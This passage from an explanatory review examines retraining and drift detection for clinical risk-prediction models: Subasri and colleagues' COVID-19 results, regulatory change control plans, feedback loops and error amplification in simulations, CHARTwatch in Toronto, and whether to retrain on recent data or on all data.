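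The team optimised the interval, the amount of data, the threshold, the sample size and the number of training passes, but they don't mention a separate period for this in the main text. If they used the same 18 months for tuning and evaluation, the results are too optimistic. For example, if 20 settings were equally good and each performance estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the setting with the highest estimate would look almost 0.04 better than it really was, on average. A hospital should choose its settings on one period and test them on a later one.

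### The gain during COVID-19

The article's main result is that updating the model when drift was detected beat a locked model, one that is never updated, by 0.44 AUROC during the pandemic (SD 0.02, P = .007). Taken literally, this gain is enormous and hard to reconcile with the rest of the study.

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked model would have averaged at most 0.56, barely better than chance. If the updated model had a more realistic AUROC of 0.87, the best result in any diagnostic group, the locked model's would have been 0.43, meaning it tended to predict higher risks for patients who survived than for patients who died.

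Yet the original model had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups on test data that included the first months of the pandemic. The overall figures could partly mask a collapse during those months, but a loss of 0.44 would be much larger than even the 0.26 loss for nervous system diseases.

An earlier analysis also shows no sign of a collapse. In the 2022 conference abstract by Krishnan and colleagues, the AUPRC of a similar model rose during the first wave. A model close to chance has an AUPRC close to the death rate, so if this model had collapsed, its AUPRC could have risen only if deaths had become very common.

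The P value does not show how large the gap between the two methods was, because it comes from a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the results and ignores the distances between them. If the team had compared five runs of each method and every updated run had beaten every locked run, the two-sided P value would have been 2/252, or about .008, whether the gap was 0.44 or 0.04.

The article describes the plotted change as a difference from the baseline model, so the reported 0.44 is hard to interpret any other way. It may be a misprint. A gain of 0.04 would fit the other results, but this is a guess, and the journal does not appear to have corrected the number. Updating the model probably helped in this simulation, but by an unknown amount, so 0.44 is not a reliable estimate of what updating would do at another hospital.

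The same caution applies to the team's statement that their framework's improvements could prevent thousands of patients from being misclassified. The number of misclassified patients depends on the cut-off, which AUROC does not take into account. The team lists sensitivity and positive predictive value (precision) among its measures, but reports neither for the updated model in the main text.

The pandemic test also does not address the largest losses in the table, which came from falls in BNP and D-dimer testing. Those falls happened before the updating simulation began, and the main text reports no test of whether updating would have recovered those losses.

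### The authors' account of the results

Subasri and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalise to places with different patients or health systems, and that settings such as the drift threshold need to be optimised for each use. They suggest adding data on patients' social circumstances and using better methods to fill in missing values. They also warn about catastrophic forgetting, overfitting and feedback loops, in which a model distorts the data used to retrain it. They call prospective validation essential.

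York University's press release, *New research finds specific learning strategies can enhance AI model effectiveness* (2025), presented the work more confidently than the study did. In it, the senior author, Elham Dolatabadi, said the work showed "a practical pathway from promise to practice". The release does not mention that the team only simulated the updates on past records. It also states that models specific to a hospital type performed better than models using all hospitals. The fine-tuning results give this some support, but the community hospitals' advantage of 0.01 is too small to establish it.

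According to the release, updating the model "helped prevent harmful data shifts" due to COVID-19. Updating may reduce the harm these shifts do to the model's predictions, but it cannot stop a pandemic from changing who comes to hospital. The release does not repeat the 0.44 figure.

### Rules on updating authorised models

Subasri and colleagues wrote that regulation did not clearly define which parts of a clinical AI system may change after authorisation. They cited a 2021 paper for this, but regulators had begun to fill the gap by the time their article appeared in June 2025. The main tool is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and the regulator reviews them in advance.

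Six months earlier, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued its first final guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 edition recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For updates triggered by drift, a plan could specify the alarm threshold, the training data and the tests that an updated model must pass.

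The Government of Canada's *Medical Devices Regulations* (2016) similarly require a manufacturer to apply to amend its licence before making a significant change to a device in Class III or IV, the two highest risk classes. The law firm Fasken's *Pre market considerations for machine learning enabled medical devices* (2025) discusses the guidance covering PCCPs that Health Canada issued in February 2025.

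According to NSF's *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published* (2026), a summary of guidance from March and April 2026, changes within an authorised plan do not count as significant. Health Canada now treats more software changes outside such a plan as significant. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the regulator interprets the regulations.

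## When does retraining make a model worse?

Subasri and colleagues retrained a model that no hospital was using, so its predictions could not have changed any patient's outcome. Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, those predictions can change patients' outcomes, which become the labels for the next round of training. Goldenberg studied this problem with three co-authors in two simulation papers, published in 2020 and 2022, and later co-authored a poster about a model in daily use.

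### How a false alarm becomes a label

In 2020, Adam and colleagues considered a model that predicts death in intensive care. Suppose it wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so the doctors give palliative care instead of a treatment that would have worked, and the patient dies. When the hospital retrains the model on its records, the mistake counts as a correct prediction, so the new model is more likely to repeat it. The 2020 paper calls this a feedback loop, and the 2022 paper calls it error amplification.

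The simulations turn this story into a rule. Let y be the outcome a patient would have had without the model, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. The recorded label is then:

- 1 if y = 1
- 1 if y = 0, the model predicts death and the clinician follows it, which has probability γ (the level of trust)
- 0 in all other cases.

Only false alarms can change a label under this rule. If the model fails to predict a death, the patient receives treatment but dies anyway, and the records correctly show the death.

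In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die without the model, and the model's false positive rate is 0.2. With full trust in the model, its errors cause 0.2 × 900 = 180 survivors to be recorded as deaths, which is 64% of the new total of 280. At 50% trust, the errors add 90 recorded deaths, or 47% of a total of 190.

The damage would not show up in the hospital's own statistics. Suppose the model also flags 70 of the 100 patients who would have died anyway. Its true precision is 70/250, or 28%. With full trust, all 250 flagged patients die, so the recorded precision is 100%, and recall appears to rise from 70% to 89%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses cases like this, where a model harms patients while its measured performance holds up.

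Retraining then makes the problem worse. Suppose the hospital resets the cut-off so that the new model flags 20% of recorded survivors. Only 720 of the 900 true survivors are still recorded as survivors, and 20% of them is 144. If the new model ranks patients as before, in the next similar group it flags 144 true survivors on top of the 180 the old model would have flagged. The actual false positive rate is now 324/900, or 36%, and another round takes it to 49%. Each time, the hospital believes it has set the rate at 20%. The AUROC does not change, because the ranking is the same.

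### The 2020 simulations

Adam and colleagues tested the idea on 31,269 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, about 10% of which ended in death. They trained models on the earliest years, updated them every year up to 2019 and changed the labels according to the rule. No model had influenced the real patients, so the team knew the true outcomes throughout.

With clean labels, a random forest updated every year did much better than a locked model trained only on data from 1996 and 1997. With feedback and full trust, the locked model had the higher AUROC. A hospital could therefore do better with a model more than twenty years out of date than with one updated on corrupted labels.

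Logistic regression failed less visibly. In a test on shuffled records, its AUROC stayed stable over 50 updates while its false positive rate kept rising from the initial 0.2, much as in the example above. The team reset the cut-off after every update, using both the original and new data. Leaving it fixed made the feedback worse, probably because training on inflated death counts raises all the scores.

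The choice of retraining data also mattered. For logistic regression, the false positive rate rose fastest when each update took a single training step on only the newest data, and slowest when updates used all the data, including the original training set. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst choices, although Nestor and colleagues had found it the quickest way to adapt to the 2008 change of record system.

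Lower clinician trust slowed the rise. The team tried fixed trust levels from 50% to 90%, and a version in which trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. Varying trust this way helped with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, but failed with the random forest. The simulated clinicians judged each model on the original, uncorrupted training data. The random forest's cut-off had risen so much that it raised fewer false alarms on those old patients, so trust went up while performance on new patients got worse. Real clinicians could make the same mistake if they relied on an old validation report.

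Adam and colleagues proposed detecting feedback by testing whether recall jumps after a model goes into use. With 1,000 training patients and a false positive rate of 0.2, the test needed 20 new patients, but at a rate of 0.05 it needed 440. Recall could also jump because the new patients were easier to classify, so a hospital would still have to investigate the cause.

The team also tried removing suspect records before each update. The ideal correction, possible only in a simulation, removes exactly the patients whose labels the model has corrupted. Dropping every patient the model had flagged came closest to this ideal. Randomly dropping enough recorded deaths to return the death rate to its old level worked nearly as well. Dropping only the flagged patients with the lowest scores did worse than random removal.

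The drawback of dropping all flagged patients is that it discards the deaths the model predicted correctly. It also improved the AUROC on MIMIC-IV even when there was no feedback, so some of its success may be specific to that dataset. A hospital should test it on its own records first.

### Limiting error amplification

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for choices a hospital could make before deployment. In most of their experiments, they again used MIMIC-IV, this time to predict death within 48 hours, and assumed that every false alarm changed a label.

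One such choice was the cut-off, which developers often set to maximise the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. On MIMIC-IV, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. The team lowered the rate to 0.09 by choosing the cut-off with the fewest false positives that still met a minimum F1 score. The F1-maximising cut-off did better at first, but from about 2002 the stricter one gave a higher average AUROC. When there is enough data, the team recommends simulating several updates for each possible cut-off and choosing the cut-off with the best average performance.

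The right false positive rate depends on how common the outcome is. A rate of 1% corrupts almost 1% of all labels if 99% of patients survive, but only one label in 10,000 if 1% survive.

More flexible models can also deteriorate faster. The team compared logistic regression with neural networks of one to four hidden layers. At an initial false positive rate of 0.1, model size made no clear difference. At 0.2, the largest network deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, even though it performed better when trained on enough clean data. A large network can learn the corrupted labels in detail. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to stop a network from fitting noise, reduced the damage substantially.

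Updating the model more often made it worse when the hospital used a sliding window that discarded old records, but did no significant harm when the hospital kept all its data. For example, suppose a hospital starts with 5,000 clean records and adds batches of 1,000, each with 180 corrupted labels. After five batches, 9% of all the records have corrupted labels, compared with 18% in a window of the latest 5,000.

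Many methods exist for finding wrong labels, but most assume that the errors are random. The team tested two that estimate how much each training record helps or hurts the model. On income data, both methods found random errors better than chance but had more trouble with errors the model had caused. On credit data, they did no better than chance at finding the model's errors. These errors are hard to find because a corrupted label agrees with the model's prediction and tends to belong to a patient who resembles those who really died.

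Two other methods helped on MIMIC-IV, though less than dropping all flagged patients. One gives less weight to training records that conflict with a clean validation set, but it slowed useful learning when there was no feedback. The other adjusts the model's probabilities for a known false positive rate. It takes little computation and is easy to add, and the team recommends it where error amplification is a risk.

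A silent trial cannot reveal error amplification, because nobody acts on the predictions. Adam and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of patients and asking clinicians for their opinion just before and after they see each prediction. This would measure how much the predictions sway them, and the hospital could leave out patients with unreliable predictions when it retrains the model.

Both papers show what would happen if false alarms changed outcomes, but not how often they do. Full trust is a deliberate worst case, and the rule also assumes that following a false prediction is always fatal. In a milder test in the 2022 paper, only half of one model's errors changed labels. That model had a false positive rate of 0.2, but it deteriorated considerably less than a model with a rate of 0.1 whose errors all changed labels. Both models corrupt about the same number of labels at first,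 so occasional human correction may protect a model more than we would expect from the number of corrupted labels alone.

### CHARTwatch and prevented outcomes

A correct alert can also change a label. If the model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the records show a high-risk patient with no bad outcome. The 2022 paper excludes this from error amplification because it needs different remedies. Contamination bias, a term from the later poster, covers any bias from retraining on outcomes the model changed, including those it helped prevent.

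| | False alarm causes the outcome | Correct alert prevents the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the label | Survival becomes death | Deterioration becomes recovery |
| Apparent precision | Too high | Too low |
| Likely effect of retraining | Overestimates risk | Underestimates risk |
| Suspect records | Flagged, with the outcome | Flagged, without the outcome |

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, an early-warning system for the general medicine ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The system estimates every patient's risk each hour and sends high-risk alerts, about two a day, to the doctors' and charge nurse's phones. The palliative care team also gets a daily email listing new high-risk patients and asks their doctors whether a consultation would help. This arrangement is the nearest real counterpart to the 2020 scenario, although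 the patient's doctor still decides and there is no evidence that it has caused any premature deaths.

CHARTwatch's labels could be falsely positive or falsely negative. During training, the team counted deaths and transfers to intensive care or palliative care as bad outcomes. An alert that prompts such a transfer therefore creates a positive label even if the patient would have recovered on the ward. Pou-Prom and colleagues warned that retraining could create feedback loops, and were considering substitute labels for high-risk patients whose deterioration the staff had prevented.

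There is some evidence that the alerts work. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% lower risk of unanticipated death after the launch, with non-palliative deaths falling from 2.1% to 1.6% of patients. However, Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), who evaluated the system, did not assign patients at random, so other changes in care may explain part of the fall. Any deaths the alerts did prevent will be missing from the system's future training data.

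Colacci, Adam, Goldenberg and three colleagues tried to measure this effect in a 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They followed 100 consecutive alerts using clinician surveys and chart reviews. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and their agreement was associated with what they did next. They trusted the alerts far less than the worst-case simulations assumed, which was full trust.

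The team then simulated retraining with different effective intervention rates, meaning the share of correct alerts that prevent the outcome. They judged 10% to be closest to CHARTwatch's real performance. If 100 patients are about to deteriorate and the model catches 70 of them, then at a 10% rate the alerts prevent seven outcomes, which removes seven positive labels from the records and leaves 93. In the earlier example, by contrast, false alarms added 180 wrong labels to 100 correct ones.

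The AUROC changed by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up. CHARTwatch's AUROC in use was about 0.76, so five losses of nearly 2% each would lower it to roughly 0.69. Frequent retraining might therefore do a lot of harm, even though a single retraining would probably do little. No full paper appears to have followed the poster, so these results remain preliminary.

Colacci and colleagues also tested a remedy, removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome, and concluded that it may help. But most of the patients it removes probably have correct labels. While CHARTwatch was in use, about 26 of every 100 alerted patients died or went to intensive care. If the alerts prevented a tenth of these outcomes, about 29 patients would have had one without the alerts. Only about three of the 74 alerted patients without a bad outcome would then have a wrong label, and the other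 71 would be ordinary false alarms.

Removing all 74 would leave no alerted patients except those who deteriorated, which could teach the model that patients like them always deteriorate. Error amplification leaves a similar pattern. The AUROC might not show the resulting false alarms, so a hospital trying this remedy should also track the false positive rate.

### Larger losses in other simulations

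The term "effective intervention rate" comes from earlier work at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, found much larger losses than the CHARTwatch poster did. At an effective intervention rate of only 5%, retraining a model that predicted death in MIMIC-IV once cut its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. Its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. For the version published in 2023, ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

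Prevented deaths may not explain most of this loss. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at an intervention rate of 5%, and to 0.41 at a rate of 50%. Preventing ten times as many deaths less than doubled the drop. The team had assumed that 1% of patients correctly rated as low risk would die because staff neglected them. In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, if the model had 90% sensitivity and a specificity of 0.44, neglect would add about four deaths, and treatment at the 5% rate would prevent four or five. At low intervention rates, then, the neglect assumption could account for nearly half of the changed labels.

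Vaid and colleagues also showed that a locked model can damage the data for other models. They simulated a hospital that used one model to prevent kidney injury and later trained another to predict death. Preventing kidney injuries also prevented some of the deaths linked to them. At a rate of 50%, this changed 185 of the 1,074 death labels in the new model's training data, and its AUPRC fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

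A model can also appear to get worse when clinicians prevent the outcomes it predicts. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated clinicians who successfully treated flagged patients. The model's measured AUROC fell even though its real ability to predict had not changed. A hospital that took this drop as a sign of drift might retrain or abandon a model that was working well.

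They propose correcting the measurements for the model's effect on outcomes. Let D be the bad outcome, A an alert, and CE the change the model causes in the overall outcome rate. The precision the model would have had without its own influence is

P(D | A) − CE / P(A).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an alert, 26 of them deteriorate, and the alerts prevented three more deteriorations. CE is then −0.003, and the corrected precision is 0.26 + 0.003/0.1, or 29%. The correction worked in simulations, but estimating CE requires the hospital to know everything that affects both treatment and outcome. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, but CHARTwatch makes a new one every hour.

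### Recent data or all data?

Subasri and colleagues got their best results using only the previous 60 days of data, while keeping the original training data worked better in the 2020 simulations. The two studies addressed different questions. Recent records best reflect changes in patients and practices, but if a hospital acts on the model's alerts, they are also the records the model has influenced most. Which effect matters more depends on how fast the ward is changing and how often alerts change outcomes.

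The findings conflict less over which patients to include. Subasri and colleagues got their best results using all encounters, but they did not report testing the 2020 remedy of dropping all flagged patients. Their labels were clean, so they had little reason to test it.

Relying on recent data can be risky even without feedback. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used glucose records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with repeated severe high blood sugar. They split the data into six periods and did not simulate the model's influence on the labels. In their comparison by sex, retraining on all past data gave an average AUROC of 0.65, while retraining on only the latest period gave 0.61, the same as not retraining.

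The amount of data does not explain the gap, because training on a random sample from all past periods, about the size of a single period, reached 0.64. Training on only the latest period seems to have done worse because that period covered too narrow a range of patients. A hospital that cannot store or process all its records might therefore do better with a sample from every period than with only the newest data.

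Retraining can also change individual patients' predictions while average performance barely changes. Bilionis and colleagues found that when a model was retrained on all past data, up to 7% of predictions flipped between consecutive updates. Unstable predictions were more common for children from lower-income households (5.4%) than from higher-income households (3.6%). These are small differences in a small sample, but a hospital that checked only the AUROC would miss them.

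Ideally, a hospital would retrain on recent patients whose care the model had not influenced. It could do this by withholding alerts from a random group. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) recommends evaluating a model on the control group of a randomised trial, to avoid bias from the model's effect on care. But Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding a tool that has become part of standard care may put patients at risk. The group would also be small. The CHARTwatch ward admits about 4,000 patients a year, so withholding alerts from 5% of them would yield only 200 records unaffected by the model, enough for a rough check on it but too few to retrain it.
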